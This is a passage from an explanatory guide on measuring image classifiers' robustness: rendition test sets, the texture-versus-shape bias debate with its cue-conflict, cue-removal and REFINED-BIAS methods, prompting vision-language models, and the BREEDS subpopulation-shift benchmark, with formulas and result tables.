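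A good score on Stylized-ImageNet shows that a model can classify images without natural texture, but not that it uses the whole outline. Random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%, so a score of 10.0% means that small patches still hold some information about the class, perhaps in fragments of contour. BagNet-33 gets almost half the stylised images right, which suggests that a medium-sized part such as an eye or a wheel is often enough to identify the class.

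In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) made two more test sets from ImageNet photographs to avoid collecting and labelling new pictures. For ImageNet-Cartoon they used a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. For ImageNet-Drawing they used simple image processing that imitates coloured pencil. The table gives some of the top-1 accuracies they measured. ConvNeXt-S is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

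| Model | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet-Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which program converts the photographs. ResNet-50 loses 22 points on the cartoons but 52 on the pencil drawings. It keeps 71% of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-Cartoon, compared with 39% on ImageNet-R. That comparison is rough because the two test sets have different classes, but it is another reason not to substitute converted photographs for real cartoons.

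### Training on some styles and testing on another

A model trained only on photographs has had little chance to learn what a dog and a drawing of a dog have in common. With PACS and DomainNet, researchers can give a model that chance by training it on several styles, then test it on a style left out of training.

The PACS dataset is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled its 9,991 images from existing collections and Google Images. Its seven classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The tester trains a model on three styles, tests it on every image in the fourth, and repeats this until each style has been used for testing once.

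An AlexNet trained this way scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was on average about 20 points lower than when the network trained on the tested style. The photograph score overstates how well the network handles a new style, because it had already trained on ImageNet before it saw any of PACS, so photographs were not really new to it. Photographs still count towards the usual PACS average, which is 67.1% here and would be 60.2% without them.

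DomainNet is far larger, with about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected images for five of the styles from image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking these images, and kept one only if both people who checked it agreed. That left 423,500 of the original 1.2 million. The sixth style consists of doodles by players of the online game Quick, Draw!

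Peng and colleagues compared training on the other five styles with training on the tested style. The last column gives the range over three networks.

| Tested style | Trained on the other five styles | Trained on the tested style |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 51.9% | 72.8–81.3% |
| Clip art | 47.6% | 65.5–71.0% |
| Paintings | 38.1% | 57.6–68.1% |
| Sketches | 33.7% | 56.3–65.2% |
| Doodles | 13.3% | 66.8–69.1% |
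| Infographics | 13.0% | 27.7–36.1% |

Doodles and infographics have almost the same score in the middle column, but for different reasons. A network trained on doodles recognises about two-thirds of them, so their low score comes mainly from unfamiliarity. Infographics remain difficult even after training on infographics, probably because the object is often a small part of a page full of text and charts. Without the last column, a tester might attribute the low infographic score to the model when the pictures themselves are largely the cause.

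Results on these collections come from two protocols whose scores aren't comparable. Li and colleagues allow no images of the tested style during training, a setting known as domain generalization. Peng and colleagues designed DomainNet for domain adaptation, in which a method may also train on unlabelled images of the tested style. The extra images don't always help. On doodles, the best version of Peng and colleagues' adaptation method scored 6.3%, less than half the score of a network trained without those images.

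DomainNet's style labels are also useful because ImageNet-R mixes its media without labelling them. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) introduced ImageNet-D, a smaller version of DomainNet whose classes are matched to ImageNet's, so that a tester can score an ImageNet model on each style separately. Results on ImageNet-R correlated at more than 0.8 with results on every style except photographs, where the correlation was almost zero. ImageNet-R is therefore a reasonable summary of how models compare across several media, but it can't show which medium a particular model classifies least accurately.

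EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, had an error of 11.6% on ordinary ImageNet images and 29.2% on the photographs in ImageNet-D. The error rose by almost 18 points without any change of style, perhaps because of how the pictures were collected or how the classes were matched. The right baseline for a sketch score on ImageNet-D is therefore the model's score on the dataset's photographs of the same classes.

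### What changes besides texture

Renditions differ from photographs in more than texture, so a low score on them doesn't prove that a model depends on texture. Each test set changes a different combination of properties.

| Test set | Texture | Colour | Background | Outline and proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Usually replaced | Often changed | Often changed or missing | Often changed |
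| ImageNet-Sketch | Replaced by lines or shading | Removed | Often missing | Often changed |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Replaced by brushwork | Changed | Repainted, same layout | Mostly kept |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | Smoothed | Mostly kept | Simplified, same layout | Kept |
| ImageNet-Drawing | Replaced by pencil strokes | Softened | Redrawn, same layout | Kept |

The tester can check some of these causes by changing one property of ordinary photographs at a time. For example, converting the photographs to greyscale shows how much colour matters. Wang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 92% to 87.7%. If the drop is similar on larger photographs, missing colour explains only a small part of the failure on black-and-white sketches. Placing cut-out objects on a white page would test the effect of the background.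 Changes of proportion are harder to isolate because they usually require an artist.

Some of the images in a rendition test are ordinary photographs. Apart from photographs of toys, which count as renditions, a few photographs of the actual animal or object can slip past the filters. A model can often classify these without any skill at reading drawings. If a share p of the test images are ordinary photographs, the measured accuracy is

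A_measured = p · A_photo + (1 − p) · A_rendition

If 5% of ImageNet-R were photographs of real objects, ResNet-50's measured accuracy of 36.1% would correspond to about 33% on true renditions, because the model gets 92.1% of such photographs right. The difference is small here, but stray photographs always inflate the scores of models that do badly on drawings more than those of models that do well. Checking a few hundred random test images gives a rough estimate of the proportion that are photographs.

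### Scores of recent models

Image encoders trained on web pictures now do very well on ImageNet-R. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them with multimodal chat models, which accept images and answer in text. One encoder is OpenCLIP H, a CLIP model, and the other is Model Soups ViT-G, a vision transformer whose weights are an average over several training runs. The researchers gave each chat model a list of all the class names and several images at once, and asked it to pick a class for each image.

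| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9% | 95.5% | 74.2% | 16.7 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% | 5.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.7 |
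| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 2.0 |

Every model in the table scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but comparing these scores repeats the baseline mistake, because the ImageNet scores cover 1,000 classes and the ImageNet-R scores only 200. Without each model's accuracy on photographs of those 200 classes, the size of the real drop is unknown. ImageNet-Sketch covers the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so that comparison is fair, and every model does worse on the sketches. The drops are far smaller than AlexNet's, which is more than 44 points.

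A model whose accuracy drops only slightly can still be weak. Llama 3.2 scores only two points lower on sketches than on photographs, but it gets fewer than half of the sketches right.

The chat models' scores also depend on how the tester presents the task. Ramachandran and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for each model, and o4-mini did better when it received fewer images at a time. Label errors also affect the scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o scored 76.4% on ImageNet photographs with the original labels and 82.4% with corrected ones. Measuring its drop on sketches from the lower figure would understate the drop, unless the sketch labels are equally unreliable.

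All the chat models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores are useful as examples of how to read such a comparison, but they don't show what the best chat models can do now.

Developers of newer encoders often report an average over several tests. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 86.6% over six tests for its largest model, without any training on the class list. Two of the six are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the other four consist mainly of photographs. A six-point fall on ImageNet-Sketch would lower the average by only one point, so anyone interested in drawings needs the separate scores.

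The best encoders score around 95% on ImageNet-R, which leaves little room to separate them. ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room, though some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since a black-and-white sketch of a Norfolk terrier may be impossible to tell from one of a Norwich terrier. High scores on either set also depend on the encoder's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that a CLIP model trained on web images without renditions scored much closer to ImageNet-trained models on both tests.

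## Measuring whether a model relies on texture or shape

Cartoons differ from photographs in too many ways besides texture to show which cue a classifier uses. To isolate texture, researchers show a model images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, remove one cue from ordinary photographs, or present each cue alone. These methods can give conflicting results for the same network, partly because they measure different things.

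### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first showed people and four networks the same objects as black silhouettes and as line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this could have been because they had not trained on such images rather than because texture was missing. The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used 16 everyday categories, including cat, car, bottle and keyboard.

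1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds (ten per category) and 48 pictures of textures (three per category). For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects it was often a crowd of them, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks had to classify a picture correctly for it to qualify.
2. A style-transfer program combined an object with a texture. It adjusted an image repeatedly until, inside a separate network, the layout of features matched the object photograph and the correlations between features matched the texture.
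3. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, or 1,280 in total. The score leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.
4. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.
5. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted their ImageNet labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

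Let n_s be the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Suppose a model assigns 180 of the 1,200 scored images to the shape's category, 620 to the texture's category, and 400 to some other category. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620), or 22.5%, which excludes the 400 other answers. Treating the 800 remaining answers as independent gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the images reuse a small set of objects and textures.

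People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The human figure comes from only ten of the study's 97 observers, and the rest took part in other tests and controls. In one control, ten people told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Ten others were told to ignore shape, but about 70% of their answers that matched either shape or texture still matched the shape.

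Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs described earlier, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network had not simply learned to recognize the output of one method. The network's design was unchanged, so the training images must have caused much of the original preference for texture.

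The network that scored 81% was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of image gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly better than the normal network. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 37% after training on both kinds of image and 23% after the further training. The further training therefore removed nearly all of the shape bias gained over normal training.

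### Problems with the images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the usual conclusion about convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They object that the transferred textures also include colours and pieces of contour, that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

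*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the objection about backgrounds. When the researchers erased the texture outside the object, the measured shape bias of ordinary networks rose by about as much as stylised training had raised it on the original images. The networks themselves had not changed, so a sizeable part of a low score can come from how much of the picture texture covers.

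The objection about icons is harder to judge. The control group told to ignore shape clicked on the same icons, so its answers can't rule out an effect of the icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their experiment, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with names instead of icons.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People in the original study recognised almost all the textures when shown them alone, so style transfer seems to have made many of them unrecognisable.

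Unreadable textures could account for a large part of the human lead in shape bias. A person with no preference between shape and texture would name whichever cue was readable and choose at random when both were. If the two cues were readable independently, with the probabilities that Kim and colleagues measured, that person's shape bias would be about 71%. The human score of 95.9% is still well above that.

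### Problems with the score

Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio itself. A model that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that matches the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. The scores are equal even though the first model matches either shape or texture on only 10% of images and the second does so on all of them. A rise in shape bias may also mean only that a model has become worse at recognising texture.

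Their third complaint is that the usual scoring only counts answers from a list of 16 categories. Suppose a network's top three labels for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. The scoring records "cat", because rabbit is not on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape's class on only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's class on 21%. Around three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

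Restricting the answers changes shape bias more for some models than for others. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% with restricted answers and 18% with all 1,000 labels. For a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), the figures are 74% and 90%.

Restricting the answers is still reasonable when comparing networks with people, who also had only 16 options. As with ImageNet-R, it keeps sensible labels outside those options from counting as failures. But a deployed classifier will use its full list of labels, so claims about its behaviour in use need to be based on the unrestricted score.

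### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppress one cue in ordinary photographs rather than making texture and shape conflict. They report a model's accuracy on the altered images as a share of its accuracy on the originals. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffle them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel (local shape). To reduce texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.

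The researchers selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and showed them to 20 people. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and three networks kept.

| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
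| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the texture filter, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With better training, the same design retains more than twice as much accuracy after that shuffle, so this weakness isn't built into the network either.

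The choice of photographs favors the ResNet-50. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they probably contain plenty of evidence for the right answer. Telling a dog from a truck is also easy without fine detail. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter, down from 80% in the earlier test. It kept 24% after the shuffle, so local shape still mattered more than texture, as it did in 88% of the individual classes.

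The order also depends on the subject of the images. The texture filter hurt networks trained on satellite pictures much more than networks trained on everyday photographs, and several medical networks depended heavily on colour.

### Whether each operation removes only one cue

The argument that models are not biased toward texture depends on the filter removing texture and the shuffle removing shape. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remain after each operation. Their texture score combines local contrast with the amount of fine detail, and their shape score measures how well edges match those in the original image.

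| Operation | Texture score remaining | Shape score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 18% |
| Rotating the squares of a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 29% |

The bilateral filter used in the main experiment leaves about half of the texture score, and blurs that remove more texture also damage shape. The filter also leaves bold patterns such as a zebra's stripes intact, because their edges are as sharp as an outline. The ResNet-50 result therefore means that the model keeps 80% of its accuracy when part of the texture is removed from the images. The model could still be relying on the texture that remains.

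Shuffling has the opposite problem. Cutting an image 224 pixels wide into a 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide, which breaks up the shape but also any pattern that repeats over a longer distance. The texture score doesn't reflect this damage to the pattern, because moving the squares hardly changes local contrast or the amount of fine detail. The formula also caps the score at 100%, which hides any detail added by the new edges between squares.

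Those edges lower accuracy by themselves. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling, so nearly half of the loss occurred without moving any squares. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but the 28% score in the main experiment probably makes the basic ResNet-50 look more dependent on local shape than it is.

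BagNet-33 classifies ordinary photographs well using only patches 33 pixels wide, regardless of their order. Squares 37 pixels wide should therefore contain plenty of information about the class, yet the ResNet-50 misclassifies most shuffled images. The control suggests both that the ResNet-50 normally uses larger arrangements and that the seams between squares interfere with its predictions.

### Testing each cue alone with REFINED-BIAS

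Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which never mixes the two cues. It has 20 classes with 300 source pictures each. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape (such as clock and hourglass) and the other ten mainly by texture (such as strawberry and cheetah).

For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline is visible. The researchers then removed bad results by hand. People identified the shape in 99% of cases and the texture in 87%, with kappa values of 0.98 and 0.80, respectively.

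The score uses the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 labels. If the correct class for image i has rank r_i, the sensitivity over N images is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

For three images with the correct class in first, second and tenth place, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Top-1 accuracy would be 0.33, because it treats second place and last place alike. A tester calculates the mean reciprocal rank on the shape images to get shape sensitivity and on the texture images to get texture sensitivity, then reports both. The preference score is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

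The table compares these sensitivities with the cue-conflict score, using the 16 permitted answers. All the networks except BagNet-9 are standard ResNet-50s.

| Network or training method | Shape bias (cue conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised and ordinary images together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
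| Modern training with strong image distortions | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check on the test because its tiny patches contain almost no information about shape. As expected, its measured shape sensitivity is close to zero.

The bottom two rows show the weakness of the ratio, which can move in the opposite direction to shape recognition. Modern training greatly improves shape recognition, but it also improves texture recognition, and the cue-conflict score falls slightly. Strong adversarial training more than triples the score, even though the network becomes worse at recognising each cue on its own.

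REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape images are white contours on black, which look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues mixed the cues because of this same problem. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks still classify 46% of the shape images correctly. But they chose classes with distinctive shapes or textures, and the expected effects of training mostly disappeared when they tried less distinctive classes.

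The shape and texture images also come from different classes, and different classes could make either set easier. So ResNet-50's similar sensitivities of 0.56 and 0.57 don't prove that it uses the two cues equally. Comparing two networks on the same set is much safer than comparing one network's scores on both sets.

Kim and colleagues defend their test partly by showing that it gives the expected results, such as a stronger shape preference after training meant to increase it. This is weaker evidence than the BagNet result, because researchers need such a test partly to find out whether that training works.

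### What survives of the original claim

Whether a network prefers texture or shape when the two conflict is a different question from how much it depends on either one. An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both fur and a cat's outline. If either is enough for a correct answer, removing the fur reduces a network's accuracy little, even if the network would classify by fur when the outline was another animal's. A ResNet-50 can therefore have a shape bias of 22% and still keep most of its accuracy when a filter weakens texture. Burgert and colleagues measured dependence, so their results don't refute a claim about preference.

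ImageNet-trained convolutional networks do follow texture more often than people do when shape and texture conflict, as originally found. The size of the difference is much less certain, because texture filled the background and people couldn't recognize many of the textures. The removal test also gives the finding some support. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy with the texture filter and people lost 2%, though some of the network's loss may have come from the unfamiliar look of filtered images.

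These networks do use shape as well as texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises many bare contour drawings, and it recognises shuffled photographs much less accurately than intact ones. The original paper had already shown, by training on stylised images, that the texture bias is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a recognisable outline. Burgert and colleagues would call those outlines local shape. A network that classifies images by small bottle-shaped contours would therefore count as relying on texture in the first group's experiment and on local shape in the second group's.

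### Finding textures in ordinary photographs

Cue-conflict images contain only textures that the researchers chose in advance. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) wanted to discover which textures a network has linked to which classes. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, they gave networks 362,880 generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid", "fluffy" and "waffled", and recorded the object class that each network chose. From these records they calculated a Texture Association Value (TAV) for every pair of texture i and class j:

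TAV_ij = PT_ij · (1 − TH_i) · PO_ij · (1 − OH_j)

PT_ij is the share of pictures of texture i that the network assigns to class j, and PO_ij is the share of all assignments to class j that come from texture i. The entropy TH_i measures how widely the network's assignments for texture i spread over classes, and the entropy OH_j measures how widely the assignments to class j spread over textures. Both entropies need to be scaled to between 0 and 1, a step missing from the published equations.

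Suppose a network labels 60% of waffled pictures "waffle iron", and 75% of the pictures it labels "waffle iron" are waffled. With scaled entropies of 0.3 and 0.2, the TAV is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.75 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.25. If the network instead spread its labels for a texture over hundreds of classes, the TAV would be close to zero for each class.

For ResNet-50, the strongest links between textures and object classes included grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons. The network classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures with over 96% confidence, which shows that texture alone can be enough for a confident answer.

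Hoak and colleagues go further and argue that texture drives how networks classify real photographs. To find the texture in a photograph, they compare the network's class probabilities for it with the TAVs of each texture and pick the closest match. Networks were much more accurate on photographs with the usual texture of their class than on others, with a difference of up to 66%. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. In over 90% of these, the texture wasn't the usual one for the correct class.

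The argument is partly circular, because the method infers the texture from the network's own output. If a network classifies a photograph of a lizard as "honeycomb" for any reason, its probabilities will resemble those for honeycomb-like textures, and the method will report such a texture. The method will therefore tend to assign the "wrong" texture to misclassified photographs, even if texture didn't cause the mistakes. Ten graduate students, choosing from four textures per photograph, agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the method detects something visible, but agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and only 13% for "cobwebbed".

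TAVs are best used to find possible texture biases to test. If a network's TAVs link polka dots with shower curtains, a tester can add polka dots to other objects in real photographs and count how many the network then classifies as shower curtains.

### Vision-language models and prompts

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model, so a user can ask it in words to attend to shape or texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the cue-conflict test on such models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They asked each model "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, above ResNet-50's 22% but well below the human score.

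Most of that increase seems to come from the image encoder. CLIP, which supplied the encoder for many of the models, has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their encoders and found differences in shape bias ranging from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. These results give little support to their broader claim that the models favour shape more than their encoders do.

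Language may instead affect the encoder during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that the predictions of language-guided encoders matched the shape label more often than those of standard encoders on a small cue-conflict set. For CLIP, the effect of caption wording is hard to separate from the effect of the training images, which come from the web and include many drawings.

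Prompts changed how much the models relied on shape or texture, but only within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model search for prompts that raised or lowered the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1, which ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in overall accuracy. The search used the test images, so the same prompts might have less effect on new ones. Prompts that asked for texture generally had more effect than prompts that asked for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. The control group told to ignore shape had shown that people are hard to redirect too.

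All those models are now old. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer open models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4, but on seven conflicts other than texture against shape, such as left against right and an object against a written word. The closest one sets the coarse structure of one image (low spatial frequencies) against the fine detail of another (high frequencies). That conflict isn't equivalent to texture against shape, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

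In that conflict, people chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, and no model chose it more than 61.0% of the time. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the requested cue. The researchers searched for prompts on one set of classes and tested them on another, which avoids the weakness of the 2024 search. "Learned tokens" are extra inputs that they trained and inserted into the image encoder.

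| Requested cue | Neutral prompt | Best prompt found | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse structure | 56% | 63% | 99% |
| Fine detail | 44% | 58% | 87% |
| Object | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Written word | 12% | 99% | 98% |

Asking the models for the written word worked almost perfectly, but asking for coarse structure or fine detail had a modest effect. Showing them five solved examples usually failed to steer them towards the requested cue. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal signals recovered the object and the word with at least 96% accuracy, but coarse structure and fine detail with at most 72%. A prompt can't easily direct a model to information that its encoder has barely preserved. A separate test is needed to determine whether texture and shape behave like the written word or like fine detail in these newer models.

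### Choosing a measure and reporting the result

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue wins when they conflict? | Cue-conflict images, with and without texture in the background | Numbers of shape, texture and other answers; the permitted answers |
| How much accuracy depends on a cue? | Removal of that cue from the tester's own photographs, at several strengths | Accuracy before and after; how much of each cue remains; a control for artefacts |
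| Has new training improved the use of shape? | REFINED-BIAS, before and after | Both sensitivities, as well as the preference score |
| Which textures has the model linked to which classes? | Texture Association Values, then edited photographs | How often the edit changes the answer |
| Does a prompt change the cue used? | Cue-conflict images with neutral, shape and texture prompts | The exact prompts, refusals, and results on images not used to choose the prompts |

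Every cue-conflict score should be reported with the share of images on which the model named either cue, (n_s + n_t) / N. Otherwise, a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% looks the same as one that names them on 80% and 20%. The score also leaves out refusals. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, refused to answer about 10% of the questions in the 2024 study.

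In a removal test, datasets with different numbers of classes need an adjustment for guessing. Burgert and colleagues use

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

When accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90% to 60%, the model keeps a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, because chance is 50% and (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. Dividing 60 by 90 would give 67% and make the model look much less dependent on the missing cue.

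Comparing training methods also requires several training runs per method. For *BiasBed*, a test suite for texture bias, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained ten copies of a network with each of four methods and scored them after every pass through the training data. Accuracy on the texture tests varied widely between copies and between successive passes of the same copy. Once the researchers allowed for this variation, some methods designed to reduce texture bias were no better than ordinary training. A report should therefore give the average and spread over several runs, and testers should decide which version of each network to score before they see its results on the texture test.

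When comparing a model with people, researchers should give both the same images and the same list of answers, and report how long people saw each image. They should also report how well people can name the shape and the texture when asked for each, because a high human shape bias means less if people couldn't recognize the textures. A higher shape bias is not a benefit in itself, and whether it predicts better scores on other tests must be measured separately.

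## Testing on kinds of object that are missing or rare in training

The tests for shape and texture alter photographs of familiar objects. An unaltered photograph can also be unfamiliar, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian given to a classifier trained only on poodles and terriers. Researchers study such cases either by withholding whole subclasses from training or by keeping every group in training and scoring each group separately.

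### Building a test from ImageNet's own classes

Santurkar and colleagues made BREEDS by merging ImageNet classes into superclasses. This required no new photographs, because each image's original class serves as its sub-population label.

WordNet's hierarchy is poorly suited to defining superclasses because it sorts words by meaning rather than objects by appearance. For example, it groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings". Its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch, so two entries at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. Some entries have two parents, which would put one class in two superclasses. Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted entries with no visual meaning, collapsed needless levels, inserted levels where a branch was too shallow, and reattached classes that had lost their parent. In the repaired version, each entry has one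 parent, and entries at the same depth are about equally specific.

The rest is automatic:

1. Choose a depth. Each entry at that depth becomes a superclass if it has enough ImageNet classes below it.
2. Draw the same number of subclasses at random for every superclass.
3. Put half of them in a training half and the other half in a test half.
4. Train a network on the training half, using the superclass as the label.
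5. Test it on new images of the subclasses it trained on, then on images of the subclasses it has never seen.

Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

| Task | Subclasses per superclass | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | Bird, furniture, wheeled vehicle |
| Entity-30 | 8 | Carnivore, fruit, footwear |
| Living-17 | 4 | Dog, bear, butterfly |
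| Non-living-26 | 4 | Ball, fence, hat |

In Living-17, the class "dog" contains four randomly drawn breeds, with bloodhounds and Pekinese used for training and Great Pyrenees and papillons for testing. The network trains on up to 2,600 photographs of the first two breeds, all labelled "dog". The baseline test uses 100 new photographs of the same two breeds, and the shifted test uses 100 photographs of the other two.

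The network must also tell dogs from 16 other superclasses, including wolves and foxes. The training foxes include Arctic foxes, which are often white, like the Great Pyrenees. A network that has learned to associate white fur with foxes could misclassify the Great Pyrenees, even if it has learned reasonably well what dogs look like. So the score for one superclass depends partly on how the draw split the others.

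A few of the groupings are questionable. "Footwear" in Entity-30 includes maillots (one-piece swimsuits) in training and knee pads in the test, and it is hardly reasonable to expect a network to connect the two. Non-living-26 has the opposite problem, because its "digital computer" class has laptops in training and notebooks in the test, which are nearly the same thing.

### How far accuracy falls

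The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

| Task | Random guessing | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Fall in points | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 7.7% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 68% |
| Entity-30 | 3.3% | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 57% |
| Living-17 | 5.9% | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 63% |
| Non-living-26 | 3.8% | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 47% |

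The networks that Santurkar and colleagues tested usually lost more than 30 points of accuracy, though this one lost slightly less on Entity-13. The four tasks are hard to compare. Narrower superclasses make the shift milder, because two kinds of bear look more alike than two kinds of mammal, but the tasks also differ in the number of classes and training images per class.

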